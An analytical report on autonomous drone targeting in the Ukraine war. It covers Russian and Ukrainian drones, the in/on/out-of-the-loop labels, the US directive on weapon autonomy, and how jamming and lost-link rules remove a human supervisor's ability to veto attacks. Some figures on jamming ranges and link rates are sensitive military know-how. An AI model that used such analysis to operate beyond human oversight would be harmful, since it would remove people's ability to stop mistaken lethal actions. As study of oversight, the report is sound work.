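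Russian officials and commentators have an interest in presenting the Hornet as indiscriminate. Dmitry Kuzyakin, who runs a Russian drone design centre, told the state broadcaster Vesti that the Americans had left the choice of target entirely to code and that the drone might hit a bus full of children. *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (Фещук, 2026) says that Hornets do aim at civilian buses, but cites only Kuzyakin's warning. In October Kuzyakin played down the drone, saying it used preset recognition algorithms instead of "smart AI", according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). Such algorithms can still select a target, so his later remark doesn't settle whether the drone or a person chooses.

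### Russian drones without a radio

The strongest physical evidence comes from the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive. Drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems. CSIS reports that those recovered in October and November had a computer and recognition software but no modem or other outside link. Without a link, nobody could have approved a target during those later flights.

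A crew could have chosen a fixed target before launch, so the missing modem alone doesn't prove that the software selected the target. Evidence of selection has to come from the recognition software and from how the drones behave. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. If nobody was flying them, that would be a clear example of software selecting a target. But drones recovered after the attack still had modems, and EurAsian Times says pilots could steer the V2U over the phone network, so this case is less certain than the wreckage from the autumn.

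By 2026 Russia had moved the experiment to the much cheaper Molniya drone. On 6 July one exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, attributes the attack to software. Operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, and Ukrainian investigators believe the software was meant to choose an object there to hit, probably a propane tank.

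Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the investigators' reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator. About six flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal. An unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer held terrain pictures for navigation and code listing the kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. Reporters saw such computers in the wreckage of two other drones, but the published article doesn't show the remains of the one that killed the three people. The evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, except for Nvidia's confirmation that the photographed computers were its own.

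These findings make it likely that Russia is flying attack drones that pick their final target without human approval, but they are weaker evidence that a recognition error caused the deaths. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. It could have hit the same wall even if a person had marked the propane tank as the target. People also decided to attack a petrol station in a city.

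The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS calls this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. Earlier deaths may have gone undocumented. The CSIS study already refers to civilian casualties from the V2U, which may mean injuries or deaths that nobody could trace to a particular drone.

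### Ukraine's reported autonomous attacks

Ukraine may have done the same two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says a group of ten drones cut their links near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, searched for targets in what he calls "Terminator mode" and attacked without human input. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which relays the claim from New Scientist, says the drones killed two Russian soldiers and had instructions to destroy everything they encountered. If this is right, the software didn't need to tell a fighter from a civilian or a wounded man, because everyone in the area was a target.

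Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says Ukraine officially maintains that it fields no weapons that can select and engage targets without people. Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, nevertheless told The New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Fedorov had access to official information, so his statement makes Kokhanovskyy's account more credible. But both men may be describing the same episode, and neither has released footage or flight records that would let others check it. Tom's Hardware reports that Fedorov also said Ukraine had recently tested target-selecting systems against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. No deaths from those tests are known.

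### The verdict of 2025 and the evidence of 2026

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. It cited weak guidance algorithms, poor recognition at a distance and a shortage of money and computing power. An earlier CSIS study had found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets independently. But the Institute's paper also reported that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day that could select targets without an operator's approval, a description that matches the V2U.

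Those launches are consistent with the verdict on scale, since even 50 a day would be only 0.5% of the 10,000 FPV drones that Russia reportedly launches daily. But they mean that software was probably already selecting targets on the battlefield when the Institute declared that the revolution had not arrived there.

The verdict no longer holds for target recognition in general. More than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them reportedly using AI for targeting, is large-scale use. The verdict may still hold for selection without approval, depending largely on whether Hornet operators approve every target. If they do, the known cases are still Russian trials and a few Ukrainian tests. If one Hornet in ten chose its own target, that would be about 1,000 unapproved selections in three months, far more than anyone has documented. Meduza still wrote in August 2026 that armies had used machine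 vision at scale only to lock onto targets that operators had already chosen.

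## In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when a weapon attacks a target only after a person approves it, as with the Hornet if its operators approve every target. A human is on the loop when the weapon attacks by itself unless a supervising person stops it. A human is out of the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets and no person can approve or stop it at the time. Armies, manufacturers and campaigners use these labels, though not always in the same sense. The best-known official policy, that of the United States, sorts weapons by different rules.

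### Where the labels came from

The loop is a control loop, in which a controller measures what a machine is doing, compares this with what it should be doing and corrects the difference. A pilot who steers an FPV drone by its video feed does all of this by hand. Under supervisory control, which engineers began to study in the 1960s, a computer makes the constant small corrections while a person sets the goal, watches and steps in when something goes wrong.

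In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, MIT engineers working on undersea vehicles, divided the range from manual to fully automatic control into ten levels. At level five, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At the highest levels, it acts alone and may not report what it did.

The military labels mark the same divisions more coarsely. The US Air Force used them in a 2009 plan for its drones, predicting that people would increasingly move from being in the loop to being on it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, helped spread the labels in public debate. It used them to distinguish weapons that can attack only on a human command, weapons whose operator can override them, and weapons that need no human input. But it also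 counted a weapon as "fully autonomous" if it had a human on the loop whose supervision was too limited to make a difference.

### What happens when nobody acts

The labels are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the operator does nothing, perhaps because the operator is distracted, unsure or dead. The attack does not happen if a human is in the loop, but it goes ahead if a human is on the loop. If the human is out of the loop, the operator cannot affect the attack at that point.

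Suppose software proposes 100 attacks, 90 of them on proper targets and 10 on wrong ones. The operator always judges correctly but doesn't answer every proposal in time, and the unanswered ones contain the same mix of right and wrong:

| Proposals answered in time | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 81 right attacks, 0 wrong | 90 right attacks, 1 wrong |
| 50 | 45 right attacks, 0 wrong | 90 right attacks, 5 wrong |
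| 0 | No attacks | 90 right attacks, 10 wrong |

Inattention leads to missed targets when a human must approve each attack (in the loop), and to wrong attacks when the drone proceeds unless a human stops it (on the loop). A supervisor on the loop who never responds in time is effectively out of the loop. Neither arrangement is safer for everyone, since a missed target may be a missile about to hit a crowded ship.

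The test has to start when the weapon or its crew has found a possible target. Somebody launches every drone, so if "doing nothing" included not launching it, every weapon would count as having a human in the loop.

### The American categories

Two days after Human Rights Watch published its report, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first public policy on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) described the directive as requiring a human "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. The directive was less strict than that. It let American forces use supervised weapons that fire by themselves in local defence, and it let senior officials approve other kinds.

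The directive's 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), never uses the word "loop". It has these categories:

| Category | Definition | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Once activated, the weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | In the loop |
| Autonomous | Once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | On or out of the loop |
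| Operator-supervised autonomous, a subtype of autonomous | Operators can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs | On the loop |

The distinction depends on who selects the target. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, complained that nobody knew whether "select" meant anything more than "detect". The 2023 glossary defines selection as identifying a target "for engagement", so software that only detects a tank has not selected it.

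An operator may also select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Neither a general class nor a particular model of tank counts as a group. A drone sent to attack any tank of one model in a district is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the model and the district.

Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may, on its own, find and track possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target. The category includes homing missiles that lock on after launch, provided the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will find only targets an operator has selected. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise does not count a loitering munition as autonomous if it waits for the right moment to attack a target a person has designated.

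*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers ordinary systems that armies have used for decades. The Israeli Harpy, which has found and attacked radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, arguably fits that definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

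### Human judgment and the senior review

The directive requires designers to build both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. It doesn't specify a level. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in a 2016 statement that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives the example of a defence against drones, which may need less human input during the attack than a loitering munition in a city. A commander can therefore exercise judgment in advance, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, without anyone approving each target.

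The Lieber Institute article also takes the standard to mean that operators must be able to override the weapon when necessary. This goes further than the directive's wording, since the autonomous category includes weapons that no operator supervises. The closest support is one of the department's AI principles, which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways but doesn't require that a person be able to do so during every attack.

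Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it, unless an exemption applies. They check, among other things, that the weapon's method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they also check that tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

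A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review. This could be awkward for an army that retrains its recognition software every few days, because someone would have to decide each time whether the change was substantial.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
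- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again selecting only equipment
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, as some electronic attacks do

The directive does not ban any type of weapon, as Lawfare points out. A former official whose office rewrote it said in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed it prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside seemed to think the department was stockpiling them.

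### Degraded or lost communications

The Department of Defense's original 2012 text had an explicit rule for lost links. If communications with a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform were degraded or lost, the weapon was to engage only targets that an authorised human operator had already selected. The 2023 version omits this rule. Its nearest equivalent requires all the weapons it covers to complete an engagement within the time and area their commander and operator intended, or else end it or get further input from the operator.

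A drone has to end an engagement or get further input only if it can't keep to the limits set for it. Losing its link rules out further input, but doesn't necessarily prevent the drone from keeping to those limits. The glossary lists jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, and adds that minimising failures doesn't mean never engaging a target.

The omission probably changes less than it seems to. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs the senior review unless another exemption applies. The 2012 rule similarly kept such a drone out of the semi-autonomous category. The 2023 revision also added the exemption for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels, set up a working group to support the senior reviewers, and required AI in weapons to follow the ethical principles the department adopted in 2020.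 Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the department had removed "human" before "operator", but this changed only the wording, because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

### Revisions in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. The 2023 text still seems to be the latest published version.

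The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but also requires AI systems to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. If the new directive applied that definition to every attack, a drone without a communications link would have difficulty meeting it.

A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 raises the same difficulty. It would write the review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or stop them, and keep records of how they selected targets. Taken literally, this would rule out a drone that nobody can reach after launch, which the 2023 directive permits after review.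 The bill is only a committee draft and could change at later stages.

Military doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The new text describes current "human in the loop" systems as ones in which a person initiates actions, and predicts systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. It also says future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The Air Force expected much the same shift in 2009. The guidance defines "in the loop" more narrowly than usual, because it leaves out a person who only approves a target that software has proposed.

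### Where the labels and the categories part

The biggest difference is in the meaning of "autonomous". In everyday use it often means that no human is involved. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared the two vocabularies and pointed out that the Pentagon's category also includes weapons with a human on the loop, a supervisor who can stop the weapon.

Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon also assess supervision differently. The directive classes a weapon as operator-supervised if its design lets operators intervene. Human Rights Watch also considers whether the supervision works in practice. If a supervisor has a stop button but never enough time to use it, Human Rights Watch would call the weapon fully autonomous. The Pentagon could still class it as operator-supervised if the design was meant to leave enough time.

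A weapon can also be capable of more autonomy than its crew allows. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", and Just Security says they can carry out a whole mission by themselves. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack, which puts a human in the loop. Just Security concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but reportedly operates as a semi-autonomous one. The Altius may still need the senior review, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons doesn't cover one with a mode intended for autonomous attack, even if crews never switch that mode on.

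### Hard cases with a working link

The labels can be ambiguous even when the radio works. Suppose an officer approves ten targets with one click. If the officer has looked at a picture of each vehicle, these are ten approvals given together. If the vehicles form a column that a reconnaissance crew has been following, the column is a specific target group and the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the click means "attack up to ten armoured vehicles in this square", the officer has approved only a class of target, so the weapon is autonomous. All three cases require the click, so a manufacturer could advertise each as having a human in the loop.

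Approving targets in batches also makes it more likely that an approval includes a mistake. If each vehicle in a batch of ten independently has a 95 per cent chance of being a proper target, the chance that all ten are proper targets is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰).

Approval of a group can go out of date too. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. In 20 minutes at 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could travel 10 kilometres, so it could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. If the drones search that circle for single tanks, they may well find some that were never in the formation. Just Security argues that the Pentagon should clarify how tightly bounded a group must be. The glossary already rules out general classes but doesn't define when a scattered formation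 stops being a group.

When a pilot uses a fibre-optic drone to lock onto a lorry, the pilot is in the loop for selecting the target, because the drone won't attack until the pilot picks one. The pilot is then on the loop for the final approach, because the software completes the attack unless the pilot breaks it off. The pilot can still do so if the lock slips to another lorry, but has to keep watching to notice. Under the directive, the drone is semi-autonomous throughout, because terminal guidance onto a selected target doesn't change its category. If the pilot flew it into the lorry by hand, the directive might not apply at all, since it excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided ones.

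A ship's gun in automatic mode is a standard example of a human on the loop. Its radar finds an incoming missile, and the gun fires unless the crew stops it. Under the directive, the gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It doesn't need the senior review if it is defending a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks and selects only equipment, such as missiles, as targets. The Department of Defense's text from before 2023 excluded "selecting humans as targets" from this exemption. The current wording limits the exemption to equipment targets, which include crewed aircraft.

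The crew's most important decision may be when to switch the gun to automatic. Doing so during a missile attack on the open sea is very different from leaving it on automatic near a busy airport, although a human is on the loop in both cases.

An interceptor drone that finds its own target could fall into any of the Pentagon's categories. If a radar crew picks out one Shahed and the interceptor homes in on it, the interceptor is semi-autonomous, provided no other aircraft is likely to be in its view. If the crew sends it to patrol and it attacks any drone it recognises, it is autonomous, and it is operator-supervised only if the crew can call it off in time. An operator-supervised interceptor guarding a staffed air base against a massed attack would be exempt from the senior review, but one guarding an electricity substation with nobody inside apparently would not, even if it ran the same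 software.

The last case is a soldier who approves a target without being able to check it. The screen shows a marked building and the words "enemy command post", with an approve button but no picture, source or explanation. The weapon does not strike until the soldier clicks, so by the usual definition a human is in the loop. The Lieber Institute article describes a similar case in Gaza, where Israeli operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person recommended by a system called Lavender before authorising a strike. Lavender reportedly had an error rate of 10 per cent, so if the operators had approved every recommendation, about one approval in ten would have been wrong even with a human in the loop. The Israeli army says its analysts examine targets independently.

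The directive addresses this problem by requiring controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the state of the weapon, and data sources that the relevant staff can audit. But it sets no minimum for what an operator must know about the target. A supervisor on the loop who has live video and a minute to intervene may have more real control than this soldier, even though the soldier's label, "in the loop", sounds stricter.

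### What a label leaves out

The human role in an attack also depends on what the person approved, what information they had and how long the approval lasted. They might approve an attack on one lorry, a column of ten or every armoured vehicle in a valley. They might rely on live video, a satellite picture from that morning or a line of text produced by software. The approval might last a few seconds, until a drone that has locked on to its target hits it, or several hours, while a loitering munition circles.

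These details can matter more than the label. One pilot might approve a particular lorry from live video ten seconds before impact. Another might approve "any military vehicle on this road" for the next two hours from a map. Both could say the weapon attacked only after a person gave permission, but the second pilot didn't know which vehicles it would hit, or whether a bus would be beside one of them.

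A label that describes only the drone can also hide decisions that software made earlier. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the weapon system should include the software that combines sensor data and chooses what to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. Suppose the software reduces 500 possible targets to five, and an operator then approves each one. The operator is in the loop for those five attacks but never sees the 495 rejected targets, and so can't tell whether the software chose well.

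### Whether to keep the words

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, criticises the phrase "meaningful human control", a disputed standard that many governments want to apply to autonomous weapons. Some people think it requires a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer can exercise it by writing the targeting code. Holland Michel also finds the standard too passive, because an army could meet it with a kill switch that nobody ever touches.

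Holland Michel would replace "meaningful" with "mindful". The user would have to be present, attentive and aware of personal biases and of gaps in the information. Designers could encourage this by disabling the approve button until the user has checked other sources for civilians near the target. Investigators could later ask whether the user had paid attention or just trusted the machine. Holland Michel concedes that it may be too late to change the official term, but thinks mindfulness could still be used as a standard.

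Part of the essay's criticism applies to the loop labels, though the essay doesn't discuss them. "On the loop" means that a supervisor can stop an attack, but it doesn't specify whether anyone is watching. Requiring a check of other sources would also help the soldier with the unexplained command post.

However, "mindful" would be a poor replacement for the labels. Engineers can test whether a weapon waits for approval, but it is much harder to tell whether a soldier's mind was wandering. Holland Michel calls mindfulness measurable but does not propose a way to measure it. The essay also claims that nobody can rush a mindful act, which is hard to reconcile with a ship's gun unless the crew does the careful thinking before switching it to automatic.

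Others would define the existing terms more precisely instead of replacing them. Just Security argues that voters, legislators and companies need a shared vocabulary to debate these weapons, and that the Pentagon should clarify its definitions rather than start again. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* also described a broad rewrite as unnecessary.

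The loop labels are worth keeping for a similar reason. Unlike "autonomous" or "meaningful", they indicate in a few words what happens if the operator does nothing. But they are useful only when the speaker makes clear which decision they describe. When Bloomberg asked about the new targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Nobody can check that assurance until the Pentagon specifies which decisions it considers critical.

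## What supervision remains after the link is lost

Once an operator has approved a target, the drone can carry out that decision without further contact. A veto, however, has to reach the drone during the attack. Jamming therefore undermines on-the-loop supervision more than in-the-loop supervision.

### The argument that the veto disappears

The argument has four steps:

1. A supervisor can veto a distant drone's attack only through a working link.
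2. Armies make drones autonomous because they expect the link to fail.
3. The software will therefore often be carrying out an attack when the supervisor can't reach the drone.
4. Unless the drone aborts when it loses contact, nobody can stop it, and the human on the loop is now out of the loop.

It is hard to dispute that a drone's remote supervisor needs a communication link. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a 2019 report from the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that a supervisor needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time and a way to intervene. For a remote system, that means "a permanent communication link". A sailor standing beside a ship's gun can intervene with a switch and doesn't need a link.

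The claim that armies automate drones because of jamming is only partly true. They also do it to save pilots and to hit fast targets, and in those cases the link may work throughout, so the operator may keep the veto.

Where the argument does hold, the loss of supervision is serious. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) judged the danger of an autonomous system partly by how long it can keep doing the wrong thing before a person corrects it. With a good link, correction may take seconds. Without one, the error continues until the drone hits something, runs out of power or reaches a limit set before launch. A one-way drone can make only one wrong attack, but a fault in shared software can affect a whole group at once.

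### When the link only partly fails

Jamming rarely covers the whole flight. Russia's Volna Kupol Garant, a system for jamming Starlink, could cover 20 square kilometres, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). That is a circle with a radius of about 2.5 kilometres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour towards a target in the middle would be out of contact for its last 90 seconds. If the drone crossed the circle to reach a target beyond it, the supervisor would regain the veto before the attack.

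A weak link can also be enough for a veto, because an order to abort contains very little data. In the earlier example, a command link carrying 10,000 bits per second kept working until the drone was just under 300 metres from the jammer. If the drone only had to receive a coded abort signal at 100 bits per second, the processing gain would rise from 30 to 50 decibels, and the signal would get through until the drone was about 30 metres away. This figure is idealised, since very strong noise can overload a receiver, and a 100-bit message would take a second to arrive.

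The supervisor also needs enough information to recognise a reason to abort. CODE, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told developers of cooperating drones to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second for communication back to a commander. Atherton, in *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare*, quotes Scharre's estimate that this could carry a snapshot about every other second. At about 12 kilobytes, each picture might show a bus pulling up beside a lorry, but probably not a soldier raising his hands. Such a channel has a hundredth of the data rate of full video, which also makes it much harder to jam.

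Relays can preserve an operator's veto over a drone far behind the front. Footage that Russia released on 29 September 2026 shows a drone under live control striking a business centre in Kyiv, despite the electronic warfare systems around the city. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) cites the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov as saying that a second jet drone circled nearly three kilometres above, filming the attack and relaying the signal. The Russian operator could presumably have turned the first drone away until shortly before impact.

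The operator of a fibre-optic drone can veto an attack until impact, as long as the cable is intact. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes human approval of every attack as "effectively dead", but makes an exception for these drones. Michael Carey, who wrote the paper, argues that such approval depends on a link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three.

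The argument is therefore strongest for radio-controlled drones close to a jammed target and for long-range drones without a relay. It also holds without jamming if the drone has no receiver. Once the Molniya drones without antennas in Zaporizhzhia had been launched, nobody could have vetoed an attack.

### Five lost-link rules

A lost-link rule determines what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. For an armed drone, that includes whether an attack goes ahead. Civil drones have lost-link rules too. CFI Notebook, a flight-training reference, says a lost-link plan should include a route, places to circle, altitudes and points at which to end the flight if the drone can't be recovered. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* notes that procedures differ between makers and operators, which makes it harder for air traffic controllers to predict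 what a drone will do.

Suppose a crew sends a drone along a supply road. The operator sees a military lorry on live video, marks it and approves the attack. Jamming cuts the link 20 seconds before impact. What happens next depends on the rule:

| Lost-link rule | What happens to the lorry | Human decision that still governs an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone turns back and the lorry escapes | A new approval, once the link is back |
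| Loiter | The drone circles, and attacks only if the link returns and the operator confirms | A new approval |
| Self-destruct | The drone destroys itself and the lorry escapes | None is needed, because there is no attack |
| Continue on the marked target | The drone attacks the lorry and nobody can call it off | The approval of that lorry |
| Continue searching | The drone attacks the lorry, or another vehicle if it loses the first | The choice of area, type of target and time limit |

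A drone that loiters after losing its link needs another rule if the link is still down when the battery runs low. Self-destruction prevents the planned attack but may injure people below, and the ICRC warns that even an immediate stop in the wrong place can do harm.

The last two rules lead to different results if the lorry drives under trees and the tracker loses it. A drone that may attack only the marked target must break off if it can't find the lorry again. A drone that may continue searching can attack the next vehicle its software recognises as military, even though the operator has never seen that vehicle.

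The two drones differ even more if jamming cuts the link a minute earlier, before the operator has marked a target. The drone that may attack only a marked target then has nothing to attack, while the one that continues searching can still find a target and attack it. A manufacturer could truthfully say that either drone completes its mission after losing the link, so a buyer needs to ask what happens if nobody has chosen a target by then.

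Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer, proposed a compromise in a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute. In his scenario, jamming cuts off several reconnaissance drones soon after launch. They fly to a series of areas that planners chose beforehand and look for equipment on a target list. When a drone finds a target, it works out the target's coordinates, then flies back towards where it lost contact, and on towards its operator, until the link returns. The unit can then use the coordinates to direct artillery.

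People would still decide whether to fire, but the information would reach them late. If the drone had to fly back 5 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour, its report would be three minutes old. A three-minute delay may be acceptable for a parked missile launcher, but a lorry moving at 50 kilometres an hour would have gone 2.5 kilometres. Corbett says the necessary techniques exist but that no single military drone yet combines them.

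### Abort or continue

If the lost-link rule is to abort, the enemy can save the target just by jamming the link, without having to bring down the drone or confuse its software. If the rule is to continue, jamming no longer protects the target, but it prevents the supervisor from stopping a mistake.

Suppose operators approve 100 attacks, and circumstances then change in five of them so that the operator would call the attack off. Jamming cuts the link in 60 cases, including three of those five. If the drones abort when they lose the link, they carry out 38 proper attacks and no wrong ones, whereas if they continue, they carry out 95 proper attacks and three wrong ones.

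The army thus makes 57 more proper attacks and three more wrong ones, a ratio of 19 to one. More jamming would raise both numbers but leave the ratio the same, provided it affected both kinds of attack equally. Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on what the wrong attacks hit, since hitting a bus full of passengers is much worse than hitting an empty lorry.

How much an enemy jams also depends on the rule for what drones do when they lose the link. An enemy who knows that they abort has good reason to jam more. If the drones instead continue to a target the operator has already marked, jamming helps the enemy only if it cuts the link before the operator marks one.

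In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposes removing only the permissions that depend on the information a drone has lost. A drone that may no longer attack could still track the target, move to a better position, relay data or go home. Some kinds of target could remain open to attack if several independent sensors on the drone agreed, while others would need fresh confirmation from outside. Oktenli concedes that an enemy will jam to create a safe area if jamming restricts what a weapon may do, but he argues that leaving the weapon's full permissions in place "converts uncertainty into permission".

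This makes the abort rule less wasteful but doesn't remove the dilemma. If the drone may not attack the lorry, the lorry is safe while the jamming lasts. Tracking it is useful for a large drone with hours of fuel, but much less so for an FPV drone whose battery is nearly empty. Allowing attacks on some kinds of target is more useful to the army, but the supervisor can then no longer veto attacks on those targets.

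Jamming can also be intermittent. If a drone regains its full permissions as soon as one signal looks normal, an enemy can switch a jammer on and off to influence when the drone may attack. Short bursts can use fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". A drone should lose a permission as soon as the evidence for it fails, and regain it only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, a second source has confirmed it or an operator has given new input. He would also tie each approval to the evidence behind it, so that an approval for one tracked lorry couldn't carry over to another after a gap.

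The same caution shouldn't apply to an order to stop. If the link returns for half a second, that may be the supervisor's only chance to prevent a mistake. A drone could reasonably obey a single authenticated abort message while requiring much more before it resumed an attack.

### Decisions made before the link fails

Jamming is less of a problem for an approval given in advance than for a veto, which must still reach the drone. This is part of the case for exercising human judgment before launch. A former Pentagon official argues in War on the Rocks that talk of a "loop" falsely implies continuous oversight, which even many conventional weapons don't have. An artillery shell can't be recalled either, but it usually lands within a minute or two, while a loitering munition may still be searching hours after the last human decision.

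An old approval is weaker because the scene may have changed since the person saw it. A clock on the drone can limit the approval's age without any link. Suppose an approval expires after 60 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers about 1.7 kilometres in that time. If the operator approves the attack at the edge of a jammed circle with a smaller radius than that, the drone can still reach a target at the centre. To make the approval expire first, the enemy has to jam a wider circle, with an area of nearly 9 square kilometres. Doubling the limit to two minutes quadruples that area to about 35 square kilometres. A longer limit therefore makes it harder for the enemy to stop the attack by jamming, but lets the drone act on older information.

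Carey proposes limiting autonomy by place as well as time. Commanders would divide the map into cells, rate the risk in each, and set how much autonomy a certified drone may use there and for how long. A drone might attack a defined type of target by itself over empty ground but need direct human control near a hospital. It would change modes when it crossed a boundary and drop to its most restrictive mode when its time window expired. Each boundary would carry a record of who drew it and when, so investigators could later check that decision.

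The crew loads these limits before launch, so jamming the link can't remove them, but the drone needs an accurate position to apply them. Carey accepts that onboard navigation drifts, and would bar a drone from operating autonomously in a cell when the drone's position is too uncertain. The cheap accelerometer in the earlier example was 1,800 metres out after ten minutes, so a cell for unsupervised attacks might need a buffer of several kilometres around any village. Spoofing is a more direct threat, because an enemy who shifts the drone's estimated position could make it apply the rules for an empty field over a town. If civilians move into a cell after the link fails, the commander can no longer change the cell's rating on the drone.

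### What fielded drones do

Abort rules are clearest in drones whose makers or users want them to stop when the link is lost. The US Air Force's Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft, lands itself at an emergency airfield if it loses its link, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. It carries no weapons, so landing protects the aircraft and people on the ground without giving up an attack.

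Blaze, an interceptor from the Latvian company Origin Robotics, shows that an armed drone can follow an abort rule too. Its software finds and approaches a hostile drone, and Janes reports that the operator must visually confirm the target once Blaze is within striking range. The operator can order it to attack, return or self-destruct. EDR Magazine's *DSEI 2025* describes an uplink built to resist jamming and a self-destruct system that activates if the interceptor loses communication, malfunctions or leaves its permitted area. If these company claims are right, jamming that breaks the link can still save the target, so Blaze's usefulness depends on how well its link resists jamming.

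Ukraine's Hornet, by contrast, continues towards the target its operator has locked if it loses its connection in the final dive, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in Ukraine's 413th Regiment. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN quotes him in its summary of an August 2026 Business Insider article. He says steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes break the drone's Starlink connection because the antenna loses its line of sight to the satellite. The supervisor can therefore lose the veto in the final dive even without jamming. Zhluktenko's account doesn't cover what a Hornet does if it loses contact before anyone has marked a target.

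In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in lorries. By its own account, some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the bases and the aircraft parked there in advance, so the drones were not on an open-ended search. But software apparently had to recognise a target before the warhead could go off, and nobody could veto that step once the signal was lost.

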